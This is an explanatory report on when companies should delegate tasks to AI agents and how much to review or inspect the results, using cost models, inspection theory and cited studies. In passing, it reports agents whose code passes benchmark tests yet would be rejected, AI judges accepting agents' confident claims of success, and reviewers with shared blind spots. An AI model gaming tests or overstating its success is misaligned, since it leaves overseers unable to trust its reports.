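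The newest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from using a better model, not from delegating.

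Savings of these sizes would change the running example considerably. The table below keeps the 3% failure rate and the $10 agent cost, treats the $200 as the cost of a person's time, and reduces that time by each measured amount.

| Source of the saving | Reduction in the person's time | Net saving per task | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | $26 | 1.4 weeks |
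| METR staff transcripts, lowest | 1.5 times as fast | $57 | 4.0 weeks |
| Survey, median self-report | 3 times as fast | $123 | 9.5 weeks |
| METR staff transcripts, highest | 13 times as fast | $175 | 13.8 weeks |
| Running example | No time at all | $190 | 15.1 weeks |

The new recruits' 4% would save $8, less than the cost of running the agent. The shorter limits are somewhat too pessimistic if a person who stays involved also catches some failures, because that would lower the 3%.

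A model's speed alone is a poor guide to whether a task is worth delegating. OpenAI announced in 2025 that frontier models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark "roughly 100x faster" than experts. The experts took 404 minutes per task on average and 109 minutes to review a draft. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, GPT-5 makes the whole job between 1.1 and 3.6 times as fast, depending on how much work the bad drafts need. Because of the review time, even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly would make the job at most 3.7 times as fast.

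Saving time on one step may also not produce more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that successive generations of AI coding tools had together raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. They attribute the gap to human work that remains a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. A company should therefore ask what its employees do with the hours they get back before it counts the full cost of doing a task by hand as a saving.

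### Which tasks to delegate first

The company also learns about its agent by delegating tasks, and it learns sooner and at lower cost when failures surface quickly. Suppose it thinks a new agent's silent failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. On some tasks, failures surface after a week on average and cost $700 each, while on others they take 12 weeks on average and cost $5,100 each.

| Silent failure rate | Value of a task with one-week delay | Value of a task with 12-week delay |
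| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $183 | $139 |
| 10% | $120 | −$320 |
| Average of the two | $151.50 | −$90.50 |

The quick-feedback tasks are worth delegating at either failure rate. If the company delegates 200 of them over two weeks, it can expect two failures from the good agent or 20 from the bad one, and nearly all will have surfaced a month later. Even with the bad agent, this trial earns $24,000. A trial on 200 slow-feedback tasks would lose $64,000 with the bad agent, and only about a third of the failures would have surfaced by the same date.

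On the initial evidence, the company shouldn't delegate the slow tasks, since it would lose an average of $90.50 on each. But if the failure rate on the quick tasks also holds for the slow ones, the company can use the trial to decide whether to go ahead. It has a 50% chance of learning that each slow task is worth $139, so the information is worth $69.50 for every slow task it might delegate. The company also gets the answer while it is probably still using the same model, which would be less likely after a delay of many months.

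### Does reliability carry over to slow-feedback tasks?

Learning from quick tasks helps only if the slow tasks fail at a similar rate, and they might not. In the example, the company needs to be at least 70% sure that the slow tasks also have the 1% failure rate before delegating them, because delegating loses $320 a task if the company is wrong and gains only $139 if it is right.

There is good reason to expect a difference, because whatever exposes mistakes quickly to the company often exposes them to the agent too, which can then correct them before finishing. In the CAD study, silent failures became much rarer when the software made the agent measure its part before declaring it done. A company that estimated its silent failure rate from parts the agent could measure would greatly underestimate the rate for parts the agent couldn't measure. Rates also vary between tasks that look alike.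 They differed 25-fold between Advani's telecom conversations and the airline and retail ones.

Other evidence suggests that agents' success on easily checked work overstates their success on other work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) raises the same doubt about METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, because much of the evidence for that finding comes from tasks with clear answers. A direct test would compare one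 agent's silent failure rate on quick-feedback and slow-feedback work, which none of these studies did.

The objection therefore seems right about good results, but the quick tasks should still come first, because they are worth delegating even if the company learns nothing from them about the slow ones. Bad results probably carry over better than good ones, since an agent that fails silently in 10% of tasks where it can see its mistakes is unlikely to fail silently in only 1% of tasks where it can't. A company can therefore use a trial on quick tasks to rule an agent out for slow work, but it needs more evidence before assigning the agent that work.

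The company first needs evidence from the slow tasks themselves, so it has to check some of them directly instead of waiting for failures to surface. With a 12-week delay, delegation breaks even at a failure rate of 3.7%. By the 3/n rule, the company would therefore need about 80 checks without a failure, and Lijo would require that for each kind of task separately. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test less than half the time, so a larger sample that allows a few failures would be fairer. Some of the sample can come from last year's slow tasks, whose outcomes the company already knows, as long as the agent can't look those outcomes up.

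## Deciding how much to review before use

So far the company has either used the agent's results unread or kept the task for its own people. It can also review each result before use, which pays when:

cost of the review < p × d × loss avoided

Here p is the silent failure rate and d is the review's detection probability. The loss avoided is what the company would have lost by finding the failure later, excluding the repair, which it has to make either way.

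### A review in the running example

Suppose 3% of tasks fail, and a review costs $25 and catches 70% of failures. Each week a failure stays hidden adds $400 to its cost. If failures would otherwise stay hidden for T weeks, the review saves an average of 0.03 × 0.7 × 400T, or 8.40T dollars, per task. That is more than $25 only if T is more than about three weeks. A company whose customers report mistakes within days should skip this review, even though it would catch most mistakes.

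The review also changes which tasks are worth delegating. With review, the value of delegating a task is:

200 − 10 − 25 − 0.03(300 + 0.3 × 400T) = 156 − 3.60T dollars

This reaches zero at about 43 weeks, compared with 15 weeks without review.

| Average delay | Value without review | Value with review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | $169 | $152 |
| 3 weeks | $145 | $145 |
| 6 weeks | $109 | $134 |
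| 12 weeks | $37 | $113 |
| 20 weeks | −$59 | $84 |

These figures probably overstate the review's value, because they assume that the failures it catches would have stayed hidden as long as the ones it misses. A mistake that is obvious to a reviewer is often obvious to a customer too. Suppose the failures a reviewer would catch surface after four weeks and the others after about 11, which keeps the average at six weeks. The review then saves $34 a task instead of $50, and its net benefit falls from $25 to less than $9.

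False alarms add to the cost. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good results and each rejection costs $60 to sort out, the review costs nearly $3 more per task.

### Reviewing everything or nothing

If the tasks are alike and the company picks which ones to review at random, reviewing half of them brings exactly half the net benefit of reviewing them all. The company should therefore review every task if that benefit is positive and none if it is negative.

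The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming applied this rule to parts arriving at a factory. According to Baudin (2017), he proposed it in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, where he denounced the usual practice of accepting or rejecting whole batches based on a sample. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) gives the break-even defect rate as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the defect rate is above break-even and none if it is below.

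One of Deming's examples is a television maker that spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, when a bad one would cost $30 to fix later. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were, so testing them all wasted almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked every one.

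Deming's version assumes that the factory tests every finished product, that a bad part always makes the product fail this test, and that a good part never does. It also covers only one kind of part and assumes that replacements are available. An agent's work usually has no such final test, so the company needs to know T as well as p. The all-or-none result still holds when inspectors make errors, provided that failures are independent and equally likely, and that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each item.

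The process also has to be stable. Papadakis, who examined several manufacturing cases in which practice followed Deming's rule, points out that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and excludes batches made while the process was out of control. An agent's failure rate can change suddenly with a new model or a broken tool, and a persistent fault means that failures are no longer independent. Even when the rule calls for no inspection, the company should therefore still check enough work to know that the process hasn't changed, as SPC for Excel advises for suppliers.

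With a six-week delay, the break-even failure rate for the $25 review is 25 ÷ (0.7 × 2,400), or about 1.5%. From a sample of 200 tasks, the company estimated its failure rate at between 1.4% and 6.4%. Almost all of that range is above the break-even rate, so the company should review every task if its tasks are alike.

If they aren't, it should apply the rule to each group separately. In an earlier example, failures surfaced after two weeks in 80 of the 100 weekly tasks and after 22 weeks in the other 20, which lost $83 each. Reviewing the 80 would save only $17 a task, less than the review costs. Reviewing the 20 would save $185 a task and turn the $83 loss into a $77 gain, so the company could keep delegating them. Reviewing only those 20 would be worth $656 a week more than reviewing all 100.

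### How thorough a review should be

A reviewer can also spend more or less time on each task. The first few minutes usually find the most, because an experienced reviewer starts with the likeliest mistakes. A standard way to model these diminishing returns is:

d = 1 − e^(−s/k)

Here s is the amount spent on the review and k is the average amount it takes to find a failure that is present. A $25 review that catches 70% of failures implies a k of about $21. The company should keep reviewing until another dollar of review prevents only a dollar of expected loss. If L is the loss avoided by catching a failure, this happens at:

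s = k × ln(pL/k)

If pL is less than k, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

| Average delay | Best spending per task | Failures caught | Net benefit | Net benefit of the $25 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks | $11 | 42% | $4 | $0 |
| 6 weeks | $26 | 71% | $25 | $25 |
| 12 weeks | $40 | 86% | $83 | $76 |
| 20 weeks | $51 | 91% | $168 | $143 |

A brief review is now worth its cost once failures stay hidden for more than about 1.7 weeks. Each time the delay doubles, the best amount to spend on review rises by about $14. All tasks of one kind should still get the same review, but the amount spent on it can now vary instead of being either $25 or nothing.

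*Counting the Bandages*, by Lijo, uses this model to show that a better agent can save checking time without reducing the number of escaped mistakes. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while an escaped mistake wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, someone who checks for the best length of time lets through mistakes in 0.85% of drafts, whatever the agent's error rate. They stop when the remaining risk is too low to justify more searching, and that level depends only on these three times. A better agent therefore reduces escaped mistakes only once its error rate falls below 0.85%, whereas making the work easier to check reduces both checking time and escaped mistakes.

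To show at 95% confidence that an agent is good enough to go unchecked at these costs, the company would need 352 checked drafts in a row without a mistake.

Lijo also calculates how much time a worker loses by trusting the agent too much. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra mistakes. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes. The exact figures depend on the exponential formula, and with other detection curves the escape rate no longer stays constant. But overtrust did not lead to fewer escaped mistakes in any of the 12 comparisons Lijo ran with other curves.

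Late discovery is a likely cause of this kind of overtrust. After four weeks, the company's incident log showed a failure rate of 0.8% and an average delay of 1.2 weeks before discovery. Based on those figures, the $25 review seems to save $2.70 a task. It actually saves $50, because the true failure rate is 3% and the true average delay is six weeks.

### An AI reviewer with a price list

Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs written by a smaller model, each containing nine financial figures, and some of the briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong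 (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and measured how many planted errors the reviewer caught. The first two columns of the table give the results. The other columns combine these results with Lijo's time values to give the expected total time for each amount of checking, in minutes per draft.

| Lookups | Errors caught | Cost if 2% of drafts are wrong | Cost if 5% are wrong | Cost if 10% are wrong |
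| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 11.2 | 23.4 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 48% | 15.2 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The first lookup was the most useful because the reviewer was good at choosing where to look, picking the line with the error about twice as often as a random choice would have. Each later lookup raised the catch rate by only eight or nine percentage points, with no further decline. At these catch rates, a single lookup is the best policy when between about 1.6% and 5.9% of drafts are wrong. Below that range it is best to check nothing, and above it to check everything. These limits are rough because there were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups.

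When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much of a brief to check, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5%, 54% checked every line, and from 10% upward all of them did. The reviewer had in effect compared a full check with none, and in many reviews it wrote that comparison out. Its average effort rose with the error rate, as the theory predicts, but hardly any review followed the predicted policy. The reviewer lost little time as a result, since a single lookup would have saved less than a minute per draft at 2% and about four minutes at 5%.

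Giving the reviewer a wrong error rate did much more harm. Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with an error, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and still checked nothing.

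The experiment tested only one model, with its costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about how people review. It does suggest that a company should correct an agent's track record for undiscovered failures before putting it in a reviewer's instructions.

### When reviewers are scarce

The $25 covers the reviewer's pay, but the review may also hold up other work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add this waiting cost to the model. In their version, a team reviews AI drafts and also repairs any errors that escape, and new tasks arrive at random. Each hour of review delays everything behind it in the queue at a cost of θ, which rises as the team gets busier. With k now in hours, the reviewer should examine a draft only if:

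risk of error > θk/L

and should spend k × ln(risk × L ÷ θk) hours on it. This is the earlier rule with a price on the reviewer's time.

In the worked case, finding an error takes half an hour on average and an escaped error costs 2 units. When most drafts carry a moderate risk, θ is 0.426 units an hour and the reviewer skips drafts with less than a 10.6% chance of error. If the mix shifts toward riskier drafts while the same number of tasks arrive, reviews and repairs take longer, the queue grows, θ rises to 1.316 and the threshold rises to 32.9%. A draft with a 40% chance of error would get about 40 minutes of review before the shift and six minutes after it. The chance that it goes out with an error rises from 11% to 33%.

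So even a rational reviewer checks each draft less carefully when drafts get worse. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends on the team having a fixed amount of time. A company that sees its reviewers skipping risky drafts can add reviewers or delegate less.

In the running example, suppose each review also delays other work at a cost of $35. The review then costs $60 in total, and it pays only if failures would stay hidden for more than seven weeks, instead of three.

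Delegation can make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average time each one takes. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take about an hour each with AI drafts that take half an hour to review. In 15% of cases, an error escapes review and causes more than two hours of extra work. Tasks done with AI average 51 minutes, but the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a typical wait of 33 minutes with manual work and 42 with AI. When manual work would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time, the saving in average time outweighs the delays from long repairs, and the wait is shorter with AI.

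### The cost of checking compared with doing the work

Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that the value of an AI tool depends heavily on the *review ratio*, the cost of checking an output relative to the cost of producing it. A person can confirm at a glance that a fee was copied correctly from a fund document, so the tool is worth using even if someone checks every fee. Checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it, in which case the tool saves little time.

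In the running example the ratio is 25 ÷ 200, or 12.5%. If a review that catches 70% of failures cost $150, it would save money only if failures took more than about 18 weeks to discover, and with delays that long the company would be better off doing the task by hand. If the review costs more than about $127, or 63% of the cost of the manual work, it can never make an unprofitable task worth delegating.

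A company can also spend less on review by checking a smaller share of the output, if something shows which results are doubtful. Ahuja measured how large that share had to be for six kinds of document work from financial services, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. When a tool gave only its answers, a person had to review all of them. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the error target was met in 17 of 20 cases. Adding a second pass in which the tool checked its own work lowered the share to 44%, but the work took 2.3 times as long as with the answers-only tool, and the target was met in only 16 cases.

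The all-or-none rule still holds here, because the confidence score sorts the work into groups with different failure rates. Suppose a score divides the company's 100 weekly tasks into 50 with a 5% failure rate and 50 with a 1% rate. With a six-week delay, reviewing a task saves $84 in the first group and $17 in the second, so the company should review only the first. But scores are often much less informative than that. In Ahuja's tests on summaries of real filings, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, so a company should test the score on its own work before skipping any reviews.

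### Sorting tasks for review

A company can combine these rules into a procedure:

1. Group tasks with similar failure rates, delays and consequences. Put tasks that lead to an irreversible step, such as a payment or a filing, in their own groups and review them before that step.
2. Estimate each group's failure rate and its loss from late discovery. Use random checks and correct for failures that haven't surfaced.
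3. Measure d by giving reviewers a mixture of sound outputs and known failures, preferably failures by the same agent. Record the review time and the false alarms.
4. Calculate the value of delegating a task with and without review. If both are negative, do the work by hand.
5. If reviewers run out of time, start with the groups where an hour of review gains the most. Decide again whether to delegate the others without review.
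6. Keep checking a random sample of the unreviewed work.

The invented tasks below show the four possible outcomes. Each task costs $200 to do by hand, $10 to do with the agent and $300 to repair. The price list is from the earlier example, in which the error was discovered in week 8.

| Task | Failure rate | Loss from late discovery | Review cost and d | Value without review | Value with review | Decision |
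| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal summary | 3% | $100 | $25, 70% | $178 | $155 | Delegate without review |
| Refund | 2% | $1,600 | $5, 90% | $152 | $176 | Delegate and review |
| Price list | 3% | $13,200 | $25, 70% | −$215 | $37 | Delegate only with review |
| Six-month forecast | 5% | $5,200 | $120, 30% | −$85 | −$127 | Do by hand |

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar approach, in which automated monitors look at everything and people review selected cases. They select cases partly by the consequences of a mistake, whether anyone can reverse it, and how unfamiliar the case is. Unfamiliar cases need extra caution because past failure rates may not apply to them. Jarmak also warns about volume, since a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces one false alarm in 100 such actions but 10,000 in a million. A company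 should therefore estimate how many alerts to expect before it relies on people to read them.

The forecast is the hardest row to get right. A mistake often takes six months to surface because nobody can tell from the output that anything is wrong, and a reviewer has the same difficulty. So d is likely to be low where T is high. If the company had assumed a d of 70% for its usual $25 review, the forecast would have seemed worth $72 with review. Human reviewers may also become less attentive when they rarely find anything, which would lower d over time.

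### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Using an AI reviewer almost completely solves the cost problem. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a manual check of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong.

| Claude Opus 5.5 setting | Cost per review | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected |
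| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low effort | $0.04 | 33% | 6% |
| Medium effort | $0.09 | 53% | 6% |
| High effort | $0.12 | 55% | 6% |

High effort caught only one more wrong patch than medium effort. But if one result in 33 is wrong, as in the running example, moving from medium to high would still cost about $47 per extra failure caught, far less than the loss from discovering a failure six weeks late. False alarms cost more than the reviewer's fee. If each one costs $25 for a person to check, they add about $1.40 a task, and high-effort review is worth its cost if failures would otherwise stay hidden for about a day and a half or more.

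No setting of any model caught more than 55% of the wrong patches. Some of the misses may not be reviewer errors, since for 32 of the 55 patches the stricter tests may demand something the original request didn't. AI judges also tend to accept an agent's confident claims of success, so a reviewer that reads the agent's report as well as its work may catch even fewer.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If two reviewers each catch 70% of failures independently, together they miss only 9%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this calculation doesn't hold when one model writes code and a similar model reviews it, because they share training data and therefore blind spots. Together they can miss nearly as much as one of them alone. Without a separate specification, the reviewer has no record of what the user wanted and can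 only compare the code with itself.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much reviewers' misses overlap, using 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The reviews in the mixed pair found 37% and 43% individually, so together they would have found 64% if their misses had been unrelated.

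The mixed pair may also have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. On the 29 items where all the reviews had worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, which was not significantly higher. The same-model results also varied widely between runs, and an automated program was used to match findings to planted errors.

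The company could overestimate d by measuring it on the wrong failures. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of errors that people planted but only 30% of the agent's own silent failures, because it makes the same mistaken assumptions as the agent. At $25 a review, including the cost of false alarms, the review would then pay for itself only if failures stayed hidden for at least about seven weeks, and delegation would stop being worthwhile at about 19 weeks instead of 43. A reviewer that compares the result with an outside record, such as a payment ledger or the user's written requirements, has a better chance of catching a mistake it would have made itself.

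## Deciding how often to inspect running work

Reviewing every output is an expensive way to find a standing fault, such as a refund tool that has lost its permission to save. The fault spoils many outputs for the same reason, so a reviewer can find it by checking a few every week or two. Inspecting more often costs more but shortens the time each fault runs. The best interval depends on the cost of one inspection (C), the average number of new faults a week (λ) and the weekly loss from each hidden fault (L).

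### The square-root rule

Engineers first faced this problem with equipment kept on standby. A hospital's emergency generator can break while idle, and nobody finds out until the power fails or somebody tests it. Chipoyera (2017), in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, traces the research back to a 1963 model by Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan. In that model, only an inspection can reveal a fault, every inspection is accurate, and repair follows at once.

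Suppose the company inspects every τ weeks. It pays for 1/τ inspections a week, which cost C/τ. A new fault is about equally likely to begin at any point between two inspections, so it stays hidden for τ/2 weeks on average and costs Lτ/2. With λ new faults a week:

cost per week = C/τ + λLτ/2

Lengthening the interval a little saves C/τ² on inspections and adds λL/2 in losses. The cost is lowest where these are equal:

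τ = √(2C/λL)

Suppose an inspection costs $500 and a new fault appears every 20 weeks on average, so λ is 0.05. Each fault spoils 10 of the 100 weekly tasks, and each bad output costs the company $400 once, including repair, so L is $4,000 a week. The best interval is √5 weeks, or about 2.2 weeks.

| Inspection interval | Inspections per week | Hidden faults per week | Total per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
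| 1 week | $500 | $100 | $600 |
| 2.2 weeks | $224 | $224 | $447 |
| 4 weeks | $125 | $400 | $525 |
| 8 weeks | $63 | $800 | $863 |

The rule works with rough estimates, which is useful because a company that sees two or three faults a year can't know λ precisely. If the company's figure for λ is four times too high or too low, its interval is wrong by a factor of two, and it pays 25% more than it needs to.

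The formula is an approximation that works when faults are rare compared with inspections. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives exact conditions for the best interval when faults appear at a constant rate. Under those conditions, the best interval in the example is 2.20 weeks if the company minimizes its total cost up to the first discovery and 2.32 weeks if it minimizes its long-run cost per week. Both are close to the formula's 2.24 weeks, and the error in λ will nearly always be larger than these differences.

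### When inspection isn't worth it

An agent's faults differ from a generator's in one important way, which is that customers or colleagues may report them. Suppose that without inspections a fault would surface after m weeks on average, with the same chance of surfacing in any week. At a random moment, the chance that a fault is present is roughly λm. An inspection that finds it ends it m weeks early on average and saves Lm. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if:

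λLm² > C

In the example, inspections are worth their cost only if m exceeds about 1.6 weeks. If customers report faults within a week on average, an inspection has about a 5% chance of saving $4,000, so it is worth about $200 but costs $500. If faults take six weeks on average to surface, they cost $1,200 a week without inspections. Inspecting every 2.6 weeks reduces the total weekly cost, including inspections, to about $420.

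Because m is squared, doubling the time to discovery makes an inspection worth four times as much. In review before use, the benefit of catching a one-off fault rises only in proportion to the delay. The time to discovery matters more for inspections because a fault that surfaces slowly is more likely to be present when the inspector looks, and it would also have lasted longer without the inspection.

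### Inspections that miss faults

Factory inspections are rarely perfect. A worker measures a few items at intervals and plots their average on a control chart. A point outside the chart's limits is a reason to stop and look for a cause, but a small sample can miss a real change or raise a false alarm. In *The Economic Design of X-bar Charts* (1956), A. J. Duncan proposed choosing the sampling interval, the sample size and the limits together to maximize profit.

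Zou (2000), in *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century*, cites Duncan and splits the time a process runs badly into two parts. The first is what remains of the interval in which the fault began, and the rest consists of whole intervals until a sample finally triggers the alarm. If each inspection has detection probability d, a fault survives an average of 1/d − 1 failed inspections, so it stays hidden for:

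τ/2 + τ(1/d − 1) = τ(1/d − 1/2)

Putting this in place of τ/2 gives a best interval of:

τ = √(C/(λL(1/d − 1/2)))

If inspections find only half of the faults present, the best interval between inspections in the example falls from 2.2 weeks to 1.3, and the total cost rises from $447 a week to $775. A perfect inspection would be worth up to $1,500, three times the price of the imperfect one.

Deeb and Hryniewicz (2008), in *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes*, derive a more general formula that reduces to this one for long production runs without false alarms. In the cases they tabulate, their approximate interval is always a little shorter than the exact one. It is most accurate when inspections are cheap and finding a fault brings a large benefit, as in the example. However, even the shortest runs they test are long enough for ten faults. At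 one fault every 20 weeks, that is almost four years, and few companies will keep the same agent that long. Chipoyera's work on limited planning periods is reassuring because it finds that evenly spaced inspections may lose little profit even when they aren't quite the best schedule.

All of these formulas assume that a fault missed by one inspection has the same chance of being found at the next. That isn't true of a check that always misses some kinds of fault. Wu's 67 empty checks, for example, would have passed however often they ran. Suppose d is 0.5 because the inspection always finds half of the kinds of fault and never finds the others. Extra inspections then help only with the faults it can find, which appear at a rate of 0.025 a week, and the best interval is 3.2 weeks instead of 1.3. Whether a given detection probability justifies more inspections or fewer therefore depends on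 why faults are missed. A company can test for this by planting a known fault and repeating the inspection. If the inspection keeps missing it, the money is better spent on a different kind of check.

### How much to look at each time

An inspector who examines more outputs is more likely to see a bad one. If a fault spoils a tenth of the outputs and the inspector examines n of them, the chance of seeing at least one bad output is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Suppose an inspection costs $150 to set up, plus $50 for each output examined.

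| Outputs examined | Cost of one inspection | Detection probability | Best interval | Total cost per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $300 | 27% | 0.7 weeks | $875 |
| 7 | $500 | 52% | 1.3 weeks | $753 |
| 12 | $750 | 72% | 2.0 weeks | $732 |
| 20 | $1,150 | 88% | 3.0 weeks | $766 |

Examining 12 outputs per inspection is cheapest, but any number from 7 to 20 is nearly as cheap if the interval between inspections is adjusted to suit it. The inspector should take the most recent outputs, because work done before a fault began won't show it.

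A bad output may be a one-off failure rather than a sign of a standing fault, since 3% of the agent's tasks fail even without one. A sample of 12 has about a 31% chance of including at least one such failure. Deeb and Hryniewicz's formula in effect adds the expected cost of these false alarms to the cost of each inspection. If the company spends $300 finding out that a failure is a one-off, each inspection costs about $92 more and the best interval lengthens from 2.0 weeks to 2.2.

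### Losses that speed up and fault rates that change

So far each bad output has done its harm once. If it keeps doing harm until somebody corrects it, the loss from a standing fault grows with the square of the delay. Write this loss as aT². For a fault equally likely to begin at any time between inspections, the average of T² is τ²/3, so the cost per week is C/τ + λaτ²/3 and the best interval is:

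τ = (3C/2λa)^(1/3)

With ten bad outputs a week that each cost $400 a week, *a* is $2,000 and the inspection interval is just under two weeks. Adding a $300 repair for every bad output shortens the interval to about 1.6 weeks.

When bad outputs keep doing harm, inspecting too rarely is a worse mistake than inspecting too often. Excluding repairs, doubling the best interval raises the total cost by 67%, while halving it raises the cost by 42%. With the linear loss, either mistake raises the cost by 25%. A company that doesn't know whether its bad outputs keep doing harm should therefore lean towards inspecting too often.

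The fault rate may also change, for instance when the company installs a new model. In *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, Keller treats inspections as a continuous flow whose frequency can vary. When the loss is proportional to how long a fault stays hidden, the best frequency is proportional to the square root of the current fault rate. If faults are four times as common in the month after an update, the company should inspect twice as often during that month, every 1.1 weeks. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) applies the same idea to factories, using Duncan's model to decide when a change in the rate of disturbances justifies a new interval. More exact schedules need a failure distribution that hardly any company has for its agents. Those in *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, for example, allow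 for any pattern of failures over time and for tests that are slow and sometimes wrong.

### Checks inside a single task

The same trade-off arises within one long task, where a mistake in an early step can ruin everything after it. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job alone.

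Most participants followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they reached the first mistake. Then they *corrected* the agent by telling it what to change, and waited while it *redid* the work from that step onward. A check partway through adds a confirmation but leaves fewer steps to search and redo.

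Zhou and colleagues use this cycle to calculate where the checks should go. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. Let E(i) be the expected time the rest of the task will take, apart from the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any plan. Then E(i) is the smallest value, over all possible j, of:

u + P(i, j)E(j) + Σ Q(i, m)[(m − i)v + (j − m + 1)w + E(m − 1)]

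Here u is the time to confirm, v the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and w the time to redo one step. P(i, j) is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct. Q(i, m) is the probability that the first mistake is in step m, and the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. After finding the first mistake in step m, the user knows that the steps up to m − 1 are correct, so the calculation resumes from there. The formula leaves out the time to write the correction because the user has to write it no matter when the mistake is found.

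The calculation works backwards from the end, a method called dynamic programming. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a task has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and u, v and w are all 1. Once the user has confirmed step 4, only the check after step 5 remains:

E(4) = 1 + 0.15(1 + 1 + E(4)), so E(4) = 1.53

From step 3, checking after both step 4 and step 5 takes 3.06 units of time on average, while checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so the extra check isn't worthwhile. Repeating this comparison for earlier steps gives the whole plan.

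| Steps confirmed so far | Best place for the next check | Expected time from here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The user should check after step 2, when the two least reliable steps are done, and again at the end. This takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to step 3.

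To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise an agent that was shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Almost all of the saving came from early mistakes, where the time fell by about 29%. The time fell by about 2% for mistakes in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late ones.

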